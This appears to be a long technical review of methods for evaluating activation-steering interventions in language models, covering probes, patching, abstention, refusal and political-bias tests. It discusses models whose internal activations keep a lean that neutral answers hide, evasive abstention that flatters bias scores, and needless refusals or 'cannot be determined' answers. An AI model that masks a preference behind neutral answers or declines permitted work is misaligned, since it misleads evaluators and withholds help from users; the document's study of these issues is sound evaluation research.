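A model's activations can differ a lot even when its answers don't. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with the same financial details but different names, one typical of Black Americans and one of White Americans. The model approved or denied each application and treated the two groups equally. Yet the average difference between its activations for the two groups grew from layer to layer until just before the output. Adding a multiple of this difference in the middle layers reversed nearly all the decisions in some conditions. The late differences were not just noise, because those taken from layers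 40 to 46 also had an effect when added at layer 24.

This is good evidence that the difference can affect decisions, but weaker evidence of a suppressed bias. A model has to represent names somehow, and Tripathy and Buckmann added 5 to 40 times the average difference, far more than a change of name produces. Evaluators of a steered model should therefore also test changes of the size that occurs naturally. Tripathy and Buckmann did compare names within the same racial group, which makes it less likely that the difference between any two names would have the same effect. In each model, pushing activations toward one group changed many decisions while pushing them toward the other changed few, but the more effective direction in Gemma was the opposite of that in Qwen2.5.

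### Training a probe

A linear probe gives each activation h a score:

score = ⟨w, h⟩ + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that, for example, right-wing answers get high scores and left-wing answers get low ones. Evaluators can use such a probe on a steered model as follows:

1. Ask the unsteered model many two-sided questions and keep those on which it consistently takes a side. Record its activations just before it answers, at several layers after the one where steering will take place.
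2. Train a probe at each layer to predict which side the model took.
3. Test the probe on topics that played no part in its training.
4. Apply the same probe to the steered model's activations, on the held-out questions where steering made the answer neutral.
5. Train a new probe on steered activations, with the unsteered model's side as the label, and test it on held-out topics too.
6. Change the part of the activation that the probe reads, and see whether the steered model's forced choice changes.

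AUROC is a common measure of a probe's accuracy. Here it is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen right-wing answer higher than a randomly chosen left-wing one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Holding out whole topics matters because a model may take the left-wing side on every abortion question and the right-wing side on every crime question. A probe could then do well just by recognizing the topic. The new probe in step 5 has a similar problem, because the wording of a question may reveal which side the unsteered model took, even if the steered model has no lean. The new probe therefore has to beat a baseline classifier trained only on the text of the questions.

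| Old probe on steered activations | New probe | Changing what the new probe reads | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Changes the forced choice | The lean is intact, and the neutral option overrides it |
| Works | Works | Has no effect | The lean is readable, but the model doesn't use it there |
| Fails | Works | Changes the forced choice | Steering changed how the model represents the lean, but the model still uses it |
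| Fails | Fails | Not applicable | The lean has left no linear trace at that layer |

The method needs a fair number of answers on each side, because the probe learns little from a model that almost always takes the left-wing side.

*Hidden Commitment* (Assefa and Cho, 2026) both reads a model's choice from its activations and tests the effect of that choice. Assefa and Cho gave a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters a question and two documents with incompatible answers. The model often answered from one document without mentioning the other. At layer 13, the difference between the average activations for the two choices gave a direction that identified the chosen document with an AUROC of 0.994 on new questions. The direction worked just as well when they swapped the documents, so it did not depend on which came first.

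They then steered the model along this direction. Without steering, the model used the second document in 51.5% of its answers. Steering one way raised this share to 74.7%, and steering the other way lowered it to 32.2%. Steering along a random direction left it between 51.0% and 52.3%. The effect was much weaker in Gemma 3 1B, where steering changed the chosen source in 28 of 960 cases, compared with 2 for a random direction.

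Whether the model mentioned the conflict depended on a factor separate from its choice of document. This factor was easiest to detect at layer 17, before the response began, while the choice of document was clearest as the model wrote its answer. Assefa and Cho steered the Qwen model on 109 questions where it had given a one-sided answer even though the prompt asked it to describe any conflict. With steering, it acknowledged the conflict in 46 of them, and in 27 it took no side. Reading the document direction in those 27 cases would directly test whether the model had dropped its choice or only stopped reporting it.

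However, a probe that works best while the model writes its answer may be detecting the side named in the answer, and a neutral answer doesn't name one. To detect a preference the answer doesn't state, the probe has to work before the answer begins, when Assefa and Cho's signal was much weaker.

### Testing whether the model uses the lean

Patching means copying activations from one run of a model into another. In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) used patching to study why four models rated a policy differently when its wording changed. They rewrote 239 political statements, for example by adding "not" or changing the sentence structure. The models rated each version from 1 (strong disagreement) to 7 (strong agreement), with 4 as neutral.

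The researchers ran a model on the original and on the rewritten statement. They then repeated the second run with one activation at the last token of the prompt replaced by its counterpart from the first. The restoration score measures how far this moves the ratings back:

restoration = 1 − (distance from the original ratings after patching) / (distance before patching)

The distance is how far probability has to move along the scale to turn one set of ratings into the other. Replacing the full output of a middle or late layer restored the original ratings best, while replacing only the output of its attention or feed-forward part restored them much less.

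Some of this restoration is inevitable because the model computes its rating from the activation at that position, so replacing that activation after the last layer always restores the original ratings. Huang and colleagues therefore describe the layers they found as sufficient to restore a rating, not as the place where the change originates.

The restoration score can also be the same whether patching makes the model neutral or restores its original position only some of the time. Suppose the model rated the original statement 6 and the rewritten one 2, a distance of 4. If patching makes it give a neutral 4 every time, the distance falls to 2 and the score is 0.5. The score is the same if patching makes it answer 6 half the time and 2 the other half. Huang and colleagues noticed that patching single parts of a layer in the larger models mostly moved ratings toward neutral and did not restore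 the original position. Evaluators therefore need the full distribution of answers after patching as well as the score.

For a steered model, copying whole activations from the unsteered one would simply undo the steering. A more informative test replaces only the part that lies along the new probe's direction. Let h be the steered model's activation on a question where the unsteered model took the left-wing side, and h₂ its activation on one where the unsteered model took the right-wing side. Then

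h' = h + (⟨h₂, ŵ⟩ − ⟨h, ŵ⟩)ŵ

where ŵ is w rescaled to length one. If h = (3, 2), h₂ = (−1, 5) and ŵ = (1, 0), the result is (−1, 2). The first entry now comes from the other question, and the second hasn't changed. Because h₂ comes from a real question, the change is also of a natural size.

Evaluators should remove the neutral option for this test, because neutral answers would hide a change of side. If replacing the part that the probe reads moves the forced choices to the right more than the same replacement along random directions does, the steered model still uses that information. If the choices don't move, the model may not use the information, or other directions may also carry the lean.

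The test also needs questions with a difference to explain. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), which studies bias in models that grade other models' answers, estimates bias directions only from pairs of inputs whose grades shifted. Huang and colleagues likewise used only pairs with a measurable difference in the output.

Patching can give strong evidence when the effect is large and the controls are good. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied models that switched away from a correct answer because of a cue such as "I think the answer is B". They reset the output of eight attention heads to what it had been without the cue. In three models, this restored the correct answer in 69% to 92% of cases, compared with at most 8% when they reset eight random heads. The models could still produce the correct answer, and a small set of heads accounted for most of the switches.

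### Ways a probe can mislead

Removing a direction blinds any probe that reads along it. If the probe's direction is the same as the steering vector's, so that w = v̂, and b is zero, its score right after the steered layer is

⟨h', v̂⟩ = (1 − α)⟨h, v̂⟩

With α = 1, every score is zero and the AUROC is 0.5, whatever else the activation contains. The age experiment used α = 8, which multiplies each score by −7 and reverses the order of the scores, so an AUROC of 0.90 would become 0.10. That looks like a reversed preference, but the probe can still tell the two sides apart as well as before.

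Adding a vector causes a different problem because it raises or lowers all the probe's scores by the same amount. This leaves the AUROC unchanged, but it may make every score positive. An evaluator who counts positive scores as right-wing would then see what looks like a strong right-wing lean.

The lean may also exist in more than one place. Suppose the activation is (3, 2) when the model leans right and (−3, −2) when it leans left. Removing the first entry leaves (0, 2) and (0, −2). A probe that reads the first entry can no longer tell the two cases apart, but a new one that reads the second entry can. This is why step 5 is necessary. Several later layers are also worth checking, since they can recompute the lean from the question.

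Activations have thousands of entries, so a probe can fit accidental patterns. Evaluators can check for this by training the probe on shuffled labels, which should bring its accuracy on new topics down to chance. Even if it does, the original probe may have found real information that the model doesn't use, which is why step 6 is needed.

Strong steering can push activations outside the range on which the probe was trained, where its scores may be meaningless. In Li and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity had risen by 30% at strength 2, but its general knowledge score had not yet fallen, so a stable knowledge score does not show that the probe still applies. Evaluators can check whether the steered activations' length and their distance from unsteered activations are outside the normal variation among unsteered ones. They can also repeat the test at lower strengths.

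Just asking a model a question can change a probe's score. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, trained probes for four states, such as interested versus bored, in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. During conversations, they asked the models to rate these states from 0 to 9. The question moved the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its score at the start of the model's next ordinary reply. A question about the length of the previous response moved it just as much.

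The ratings followed the probe's score after the question much more closely than its score before the question. Someone who read the probe only after the question would greatly overestimate how well the ratings reported the model's earlier state. Similarly, an instruction such as "choose left, right or neutral" may change the activations that evaluators want to read. Evaluators should take readings both before and after the answer options appear, and compare the steered and unsteered models at the same point in the text.

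### Whether the vector changed confidence

A vector meant to reduce bias may mainly lower the model's confidence, so that it answers "unknown" more often but still favors the same side. Buttigieg, Madigan and colleagues make a similar argument in *Latent space bias directions in LLMs capture confidence, not fairness* (October 2026). Li and colleagues summarize the paper as showing that contrastive directions can encode confidence and make a model decline to answer.

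Li and colleagues' own evidence is harder to interpret. Besides reporting the near-zero cosine with the preference direction, they estimated a direction for noncommittal answers and tried to remove it from their bias vector. The removal made no difference, which they attribute to the noncommittal direction and the bias vector being almost identical, with a cosine of 0.997 to 0.999. But if they were that similar, the removal would leave only 4% to 8% of the bias vector's length and should make a large difference. It would make no difference if the two were nearly at right angles. The reported cosine may instead compare the bias vector before and after the removal.

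It is also unclear whether a confidence direction tracks how likely an answer is to be correct or how ready the model is to stand by it. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question and rated their confidence, then later decided whether to give that answer to a user or say "I don't know". Their stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC across eight models.

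Kumaran also trained two probes on Gemma 4 31B, using activations from just after the model answered and before any mention of abstaining. One predicted whether the model would later decide to abstain, with an AUROC of 0.94, and the other predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC of 0.66. The decision probe's scores formed two clusters, and the smaller one contained 15.7% of the cases, close to the 15.3% in which the model abstained. Before the model had answered, the decision probe reached only 0.68, so the signal did not come mainly from the question.

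The two probes' directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine of −0.01. This is weaker evidence for separate representations than it seems, because an inaccurate probe's direction is partly noise, which tends to push the cosine toward zero. Part of the gap between 0.94 and 0.66 is also expected, because the model produces the decision itself, while correctness depends on facts it may not have learned.

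Kumaran computed one steering direction from the model's stated confidence and another from the probabilities of the answer options, which track correctness better than stated confidence does. When the overlap between the two was removed, steering toward low stated confidence still made the model abstain more often, and steering along the rest of the probability direction also changed how often it abstained. A vector can therefore make a model less willing to commit at least partly through something besides the model's evidence for the answer.

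Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought, show a similar pattern. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) found that three such models proposed only one distinct answer in about 87% of their attempts, but proposed an answer about eight times on average before stopping. Steering toward high stated confidence after one of these proposals made the models settle on an answer sooner, cutting the number of further proposals by about four with little loss of accuracy.

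However, Cheng and colleagues found that confidence and commitment were distinct. They computed a second direction from the difference between final proposals and earlier ones. It affected backtracking about as much as the confidence direction did, but switching it from negative to positive changed stated confidence by only 0.6 to 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 9, compared with 4.3 to 6.1 points for the confidence direction.

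Low confidence also doesn't explain every kind of biased answer. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, how strongly a model favored the correct answer over the next best one partly predicted whether a cue would make it switch answers (AUROC 0.69), but a confidence direction in its activations barely predicted this (0.53). Steering along that direction had no consistent effect on switching in 13 settings where it changed confidence without much loss of accuracy. A vector that makes a model more confident may therefore do little to reduce sycophancy, even if one that makes it less confident produces many neutral answers.

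Evaluators can test whether a debiasing vector's effects depend on a confidence direction. They can compute this direction from factual questions that mention no social groups, remove it from the vector, and steer with the remainder, rescaled to the original vector's length. If the rise in neutral answers disappears but the change in forced choices remains, the two effects came from different parts of the vector.

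### Reading political leaning

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, trained probes for a left–right axis in American politics. They asked three older models, each with about seven billion parameters, to write a statement as each of 552 politicians from the 2019–2021 Congress and presidency. A separate probe for each attention head then predicted the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists calculate from voting records. The score runs from −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative.

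In Llama 2 7B, the predictions of the best head had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the scores of politicians left out of the training. A nonlinear probe did no better. The average prediction of the 32 best heads reached 0.87. When the model imitated news outlets, the same heads predicted the outlets' slant with a correlation of 0.80. This transfer matters because a probe could predict politicians' scores fairly well just by recognizing their party. Kim and colleagues could also make the models' writing more liberal or conservative by intervening on these heads, so the directions affect the output.

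However, these probes measure whose perspective the model is writing from, which may not match the model's own lean. Kim and colleagues applied one to essays that Mistral-7B wrote without imitating anyone. An essay on abortion that presents both sides should get liberal scores in the passage on abortion rights and conservative scores in the passage on the opposing view, but neither passage is evidence of a preference.

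After setting out both sides, the same essay ended by calling the right to choose "a fundamental human right". A reader would notice that sentence, but a probe could flag similar ones across thousands of essays. To find a lean, evaluators should concentrate on passages where the model is not reporting anyone's view, or train the probe on answers in which the model itself takes a side. A single left–right axis can miss a model that leans left on economic questions and right on social ones, so each dimension needs its own probe.

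Hidden preferences could be common in ordinary chat models, since Jeong and colleagues studied 30 models and found that instruction tuning mainly makes them abstain. *Silenced Biases* reports that models that declined to answer questions about social groups still preferred some groups over others.

### Whether the lean returns in other tasks

Evaluators without access to activations can look for the preference in tasks that offer no neutral option. A small step toward this is to leave out "cannot be determined" when scoring the same questions. When Li and colleagues did this for the age questions, steering no longer had a significant effect on stereotyped answers (p = 0.10). This fits their finding that the fall in stereotyped answers in the age experiment came from neutral answers. Steering still reduced stereotyped answers in nine of the other ten categories, but increased them for race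 and ethnicity.

There is little direct evidence on whether a model still shows a lean in essays, summaries or ratings after steering has removed it from the model's stated answers. Research on unsteered models suggests what to look for. Han (2026), in *Auditing Stance Asymmetry in Generative Explanations*, points out that an explanation can favor one side without any hostile wording. It might explain one group's anger by its circumstances and describe the other group as overreacting. Counting insults or loaded words would miss this.

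Ratings are the easiest of these tasks to score. Evaluators can give the model the same essay twice, once attributed to a left-wing group and once to a right-wing group, and ask how well argued it is from 1 to 10. The lean is then

lean = average rating with the left-wing label − average rating with the right-wing label

If the lean is 0.8 points before steering and 0.7 after it, nearly 90% of it remains, whatever the model says when asked for its opinion. A lean near zero is harder to interpret, because a model that gives every essay a 5 also has a lean of zero. Evaluators should check that the steered model still rates good essays above bad ones.

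Evaluators can similarly have the model summarize a source with, say, six arguments for each side, and count how many of each the summary keeps. If the summaries keep four left-wing arguments and two right-wing ones about as often after steering as before, the lean remains. Half of the sources should present the left-wing arguments first, because the model may favor whatever comes first.

Evaluators can ask the model to write the most persuasive essay it can for each side, then have readers who don't know about the steering judge which essay is more persuasive. A difference between the essays doesn't by itself show a preference, because one side may have better arguments or the model may have seen more of them in training. It is more useful to compare how often a given side wins with and without steering. With 200 pairs of essays, the margin of error for each of those two percentages is about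 7 percentage points, so a small change would be hard to detect.

Asking the model to rate its own lean would be a poor substitute for these tasks. In Martorell and Bianchi's experiments, a model's rating of its own state was more closely related to the probe for that state than to any of the other three probes in only 9 of 32 cases, and larger models did no better.

All these tasks require the unsteered model to have a measurable lean and the steering to stay on throughout. A lean in one task can still be consistent with a neutral answer in another. Without any steering, Barmettler's models agreed with different parties on a policy questionnaire than on real referendums. If a steered model is neutral on a questionnaire but favors one side in its summaries, the steering may have suppressed a general lean only in the questionnaire, or the model may already have had a separate habit in summaries.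 Evaluators can check whether the unsteered model's leans on different topics match across the two tasks. If they do, a common lean is more likely, and its presence in the steered model's summaries is better evidence that the questionnaire answers are evasive.

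## Judging refusal, abstention and debiasing interventions

The developer's aim determines whether a rise in neutral answers counts as a success. If the aim is for the model to admit ignorance, the new neutral answers should replace wrong ones. If the aim is for it to refuse dangerous requests, it should decline those and fulfil the rest. If the aim is to remove a stereotype, the model's choices between groups have to change.

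### Abstention: accuracy at a given answer rate

A model that abstains more will usually make fewer mistakes because it answers fewer questions, so the fair comparison is with a model that answers equally often. Researchers make this comparison with a risk-coverage curve, which plots the share of given answers that are wrong (risk) against the share of questions the model answers (coverage).

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and rates its confidence in each answer. We then count the mistakes it would make if it answered only the questions it was most confident about.

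| Questions answered | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 most confident | 25% | 24 | 1 | 4% |
| 50 most confident | 50% | 45 | 5 | 10% |
| 75 most confident | 75% | 60 | 15 | 20% |
| All | 100% | 70 | 30 | 30% |

Now suppose steering makes this model answer only 50 of the questions. If it gets 15 of them wrong, its risk is still 30%, so it declined questions regardless of whether it knew the answers. If it gets five wrong, it does as well as the unsteered model with a confidence threshold for answering. It must get fewer than five wrong for steering to have improved its choice of which questions to answer.

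The best point on the curve depends on how bad a mistake is. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points and abstaining scores zero, the model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above c / (1 + c). With c = 4, that is 80%. In the example, the model's accuracy on the four groups of 25 questions is 96%, 84%, 60% and 40%, so it should answer the first two groups. With c = 1, it should answer the third as well.

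Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes what looks like a move along such a curve. On factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was about the same. An evaluator who measured only abstention or only errors would have concluded that the model had clearly improved or clearly got worse.

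Steering can change coverage a great deal. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, steering Gemma 3 27B from low to high confidence cut abstention from 66.5% to 7.0% on 500 held-out questions. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) applied a published steering method to 400 knowledge questions, and abstentions rose from 132 to 316, with 197 answers becoming abstentions and 13 abstentions becoming answers. Coverage fell from 67% to 21%, but the risk depends on how many of the 197 answers had been right.

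*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) steered three models toward "unknown" on questions from PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and used a probe to tell whether a model could answer correctly. The probe flagged uncertain errors more often than confident ones, by 21 to 32 percentage points. This suggests that steering guided by such a probe will catch a smaller share of confident errors than of uncertain ones, even though users are least likely to question the confident errors.

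Steering only when the model seems likely to be wrong can preserve more good answers. *Dr. No* (2026), which steers models that answer questions about images, warns that steering every input equally can produce a general bias toward refusal. Its gated version sets the strength for each input according to how active the model's abstention-related features already are. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, gated steering increased abstention on uncertain errors more than ungated steering did in all three models, for the same loss of good answers. The increase was 25 points with the gate and 12 without it in Qwen, but the difference was smaller in Gemma, at 17 points with the gate and 15 without it.

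A gate's usefulness depends on the probe that controls it. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) tried to steer models toward correct answers to medical questions. Its probe put the chance of a correct answer below 50% for more than 93% of the tokens it checked, so the gate was open nearly all the time. Lowering the threshold to 30% reduced that share to 61%, but accuracy still barely changed. Ungated vectors meant to increase correctness lowered it by 2.6 to 6.2 points. Errors may therefore be easier to detect than to correct, which is a reason to use such a probe to decide when a model should abstain.

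#### MERA and the decision not to steer

*To Steer or Not to Steer?* (Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues, 2025) introduces MERA (Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention), a method for determining when and how strongly to steer a model. "Abstention" here means leaving the model unsteered, in which case it still answers the question.

MERA first trains a linear probe w to predict the model's error from its activations, where the error is one minus the probability of the correct answer. It then makes the smallest change to h that brings the predicted error down to a threshold τ:

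if ⟨w, h⟩ ≤ τ, leave h alone

if ⟨w, h⟩ > τ, h' = h + [(τ − ⟨w, h⟩) / ‖w‖²] w

Here ‖w‖ is the length of w. Suppose w = (1, 0), h = (0.7, 2) and τ = 0.4. The predicted error is 0.7, so MERA adds −0.3 × (1, 0) and gets (0.4, 2). An activation with a predicted error of 0.3 would stay as it is.

A lower predicted error doesn't guarantee a better answer, so MERA also tests about ten thresholds on separate questions with known answers. It accepts a threshold only if accuracy improves by more than a safety margin:

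margin = √(log(2K / δ) / (2N))

K is the number of thresholds, N the number of questions and δ the accepted chance of a false success. With K = 10, N = 500 and δ = 0.01, the margin is 8.7 percentage points. If no threshold passes, MERA doesn't steer at all. (The formula suits a quantity that ranges from 0 to 1. A change in accuracy can range from −1 to 1, so a strict guarantee would need twice the margin.)

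Hedström and colleagues tested MERA on six models with one to three billion parameters and five sets of questions, each scored in two ways. Of the 60 results, 24 improved, 34 showed no change and two got very slightly worse. The gains were largest on simple tasks such as detecting spam, where MERA removed up to 87% of the errors. It mostly had no effect on general knowledge questions. Uncalibrated vectors removed a similar share of the errors in some cases but reduced accuracy to zero in others.

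These tasks had no neutral option, so the improvement can't come from evasion. The tests give little evidence of whether MERA preserves the model's other abilities, which Hedström and colleagues acknowledge it may harm. When *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) compared MERA with its own method for reducing toxic language, MERA preserved about as much general knowledge as that method in one model and less in the others. But MERA's calibration step would also suit abstention vectors. A developer could steer only if doing so lowers risk below the unsteered model's at the same coverage.

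### Refusal: declining the right requests

A refusal intervention succeeds if the model declines the requests that the policy covers and fulfils the others. The model doesn't have to lose the ability to do what it declines. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Anthropic's safeguards block some biology work in Fable 5.1 that vetted researchers can do with Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1 keeps this ability by design, so finding it with a probe wouldn't be evidence that the safeguards had failed.

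It matters whether people can easily get around a refusal. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on 300 election-related requests that break its rules and 300 that don't. The model handled 99.67% of the violating requests safely and refused none of the others. But in longer conversations designed to test its limits, only 90% of its responses were appropriate. The two tests measure slightly different things, but the gap is a good reason not to judge a refusal by single requests.

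A steering vector works only while someone applies it. A company that runs its own model can keep the vector on, but anyone who downloads an open model can leave it off and restore the original behavior. Evaluators of open models should therefore count the ability that steering suppresses as part of the risk.

A latent preference, such as a lean toward helping with a forbidden request, is harder to interpret than an ability. To test whether the preference makes the model's refusal fragile, evaluators can reword the request, spread it over several turns, or split it into steps that look harmless. If the model still refuses, the remaining preference is mainly a reason to keep testing.

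### Debiasing: the preference in the remaining answers

Debiasing has to meet a stricter standard because it is meant to change the preference itself. The model's conditional preference should move toward balance, and a rise in neutral answers is no evidence that it has.

Anthropic's recent BBQ results show how completely abstention can hide a lean. Its models now give the neutral answer, which is the correct one, to nearly all the ambiguous questions, and their bias scores on those questions are close to zero. If Anthropic uses BBQ's original formula, dividing each score by the share of ambiguous questions that got a non-neutral answer gives a rough estimate of the signed lean among those few answers.

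| Model | Neutral on ambiguous questions | Ambiguous bias score | Implied signed lean | Accuracy on disambiguated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.6% | 0.55% | about 0.4 | 72.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.9% | 0.10% | 0.6 to 1 | 84.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 100% | 0.03% | 0.5 to 1 | 89.9% |

The ranges allow for rounding. A lean of 0.4 means that about 70% of the answers Sonnet 5 gave to ambiguous questions fitted the stereotype. The estimate for Mythos 5.1 is almost meaningless because it rests on so few answers, perhaps a dozen if Anthropic ran the whole test. The models behave well on these questions, and few users would get a stereotyped answer to one. But the scores are near zero almost entirely because the models didn't answer, so they are very weak evidence that the models have no lean.

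The disambiguated questions are now more informative. Mythos 5.1 gets about one in ten of them wrong, with a bias score of −0.91%. Anthropic says the model is slightly more likely to answer "cannot be determined" when the right answer would confirm a stereotype. If all its errors were neutral answers, the model would wrongly decline about 10.9% of the questions whose answer fits a stereotype and 9.3% of the others. Most of the needless caution therefore doesn't depend on whether the answer fits a stereotype.

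### Whether a hidden preference matters

People disagree about whether a developer should worry about a latent preference in a model whose answers are neutral. On one view, the model is like a judge or a civil servant. We expect judges to have political opinions and to apply the law impartially anyway, and a civil servant may vote against the government and still carry out its policies competently. On this view, neutrality is a matter of conduct, so there is no need to look for hidden opinions in the model's activations.

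Anthropic's training partly fits this view. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) lists the character traits that the training rewards, and one has the model say that on topics such as abortion "I don't think it's my place to offer an opinion". This trains the model to be reticent, which is compatible with its having a view. Removing the preference might also make the model worse at explaining political views. It needs some internal representation of left-wing and right-wing views to explain them well, and an intervention that erased a lean might damage that representation.

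The opposing argument is that a preference can still affect tasks in which the model has no neutral option, such as deciding which arguments to put in a summary or which of two job applicants to rank higher. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) makes the related point that bias also lies in what a response emphasizes or leaves out. A judge gives reasons, and a higher court can overturn the ruling, but hardly anyone checks a chatbot's summary against the source. Different judges' leanings also offset each other to some extent, while one model may repeat the same leaning in millions of conversations.

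Both sides can accept that the model's behavior is what matters. They disagree about how well neutral answers to direct questions predict its behavior on other tasks. To test this, evaluators could use forced choices to measure the unsteered model's lean on many topics, then steer the model and measure how one-sided its summaries and ratings are on the same topics. If the original lean predicts which way the steered model's summaries and ratings lean, that favors the leakage argument. The evidence would be stronger if changing the lean in the activations also changed the summaries.

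If the steered model's summaries are balanced, or their imbalance is unrelated to its old lean, this supports the comparison with a judge. The test needs many topics, because a correlation of zero over 50 topics has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.28 to 0.28. With 400 topics, the interval is about −0.10 to 0.10. The unsteered model should show the correlation; otherwise, its absence after steering would mean little.

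There is little evidence of this kind for steered models, so the matter remains unsettled. Until there is more, it seems reasonable to judge how much a latent preference matters by what the model is used for. It hardly matters in a model that only sorts questions into "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined", provided that its answers are right. If the model ranks applicants or summarizes political news, a latent preference is a good reason to test those tasks directly before relying on the neutral answers.

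### Political neutrality

Political questions are the hardest case because people disagree about what a neutral answer is. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that no point between left and right is neutral, because moderate views are also a political position. They say declining to take a position isn't neutral either, because it favors whichever side is already stronger. This second argument seems stronger for governments than for chatbots, whose users can look elsewhere. Fisher and colleagues conclude that developers can still approximate neutrality, and describe four ways to do so within a single response.

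Refusal means not responding to the question. Avoidance means giving a related response that doesn't answer it. Asked what share of the budget should go to schools, an avoidant model might say which ages the schools serve. Reasonable pluralism means presenting all the reasonable viewpoints. Output transparency means giving a biased answer and labelling the bias. Fisher and colleagues compare the four on five qualities:

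| Approach | Useful | Safe | Clear | Fair | Leaves the user in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Avoidance | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Reasonable pluralism | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Output transparency | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

These ratings are judgments about each approach in general, and a particular response can differ. Fisher and colleagues note that refusing only one side's requests would make the model biased, even though each refusal looks neutral on its own. Avoidance can also favor a side, since stating that schools currently get 30% of the budget may sound like endorsing that figure. Presenting every view equally can make a weak position look as credible as a strong one, and someone has to decide which views are reasonable.

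The four approaches also need different evidence. The tests for evasion apply to both refusal and avoidance. Fisher and colleagues formally define avoidance as a response that is far enough in meaning from the one the user wanted. Irrelevant nonsense would fit that definition, so evaluators also need to check that the reply is related to the question. A pluralist response takes no side overall but can still lean toward one by giving it better arguments. Output transparency takes a side openly, so evaluators should check whether the label is accurate.

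#### How OpenAI and Anthropic score refusals and hedges

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias in late 2025. Both tests treat refusal as a fault, so a model can't get a good result just by declining political questions.

OpenAI used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, one of its own models, graded the responses from 0 to 1 on five kinds of bias:

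- dismissing the user's political views
- amplifying the user's political stance
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another when several views are legitimate
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

None of the five categories is specifically for hedging. A response that hedges on only one side's position may count as unequal coverage, but equally vague responses to all sides could avoid all five categories. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors and that refusals were rare. It also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show political bias. Most of those responses aren't about politics, so the estimate is little help in judging how often political answers are biased.

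Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of prompts that ask for the same kind of help from opposite sides, such as an essay for a policy and one against it. A grader, usually another Claude model, judged whether the two responses were similarly helpful, detailed and well supported (even-handedness) and whether a response acknowledged the other side, for example with sentences beginning with "however" (opposing perspectives). The grader counted refusals separately.

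| Model (November 2025) | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic treats a high opposing-perspectives score as a sign of less bias, so adding caveats can improve a model's results. That is less reasonable if the model adds the same empty phrase to every essay than if the caveats tell the reader something. The comparison between companies is also imperfect, because the Claude models had a system prompt that told them to be even-handed, while GPT-5, which scored 89% on even-handedness, had none.

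Graders differ in how they treat vague replies. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, used as a second grader, sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one response only said that the issue is complex and that people disagree, while Claude marked such pairs down. The two graders agreed on 92% of pairs, but most pairs probably contain no evasive reply, so overall agreement is a poor guide to how they grade evasion. Evaluators could test a grader by adding deliberately vague replies and seeing whether it marks them down.

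Anthropic still uses this test. In September 2026 it reported that Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt scored 98.3% on even-handedness, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, while refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The drop in refusals makes this better evidence of neutrality than a rise in even-handedness alone. However, pairs containing refusals can still pass the test. If the scores are simple percentages of the same pairs and responses, at least 2.1% of pairs contained a refusal but only 1.7% failed on even-handedness, so a few pairs with refusals must have passed, most likely because the model refused both sides.

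Neither test measures a latent preference, but both come closer than a political questionnaire does, because writing a persuasive essay for each side leaves less room for a neutral answer. A model that argues both sides equally well behaves as the comparison with a judge requires, at least in essays.

### Applying the tests to a published result

Siddique and colleagues published their study of debiasing vectors in the *Findings* of EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026. Its main result is an average gain of 12.8 percentage points on the bias test BBQ, with vectors applied to Mistral-7B. The study also reports gains on two other bias tests and a loss of 3.9 points on MMLU, which is smaller than the loss from prompting, fine-tuning or a self-checking method. The comparison with these three methods is a strength of the study.

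The gain on BBQ is in accuracy, averaged over eight categories:

| Category | No intervention | Prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 40.5% | 55.8% | 67.3% |
| Nationality | 57.5% | 62.0% | 69.3% |
| Religion | 51.2% | 65.7% | 58.0% |
| All eight | 52.1% | 61.1% | 65.0% |

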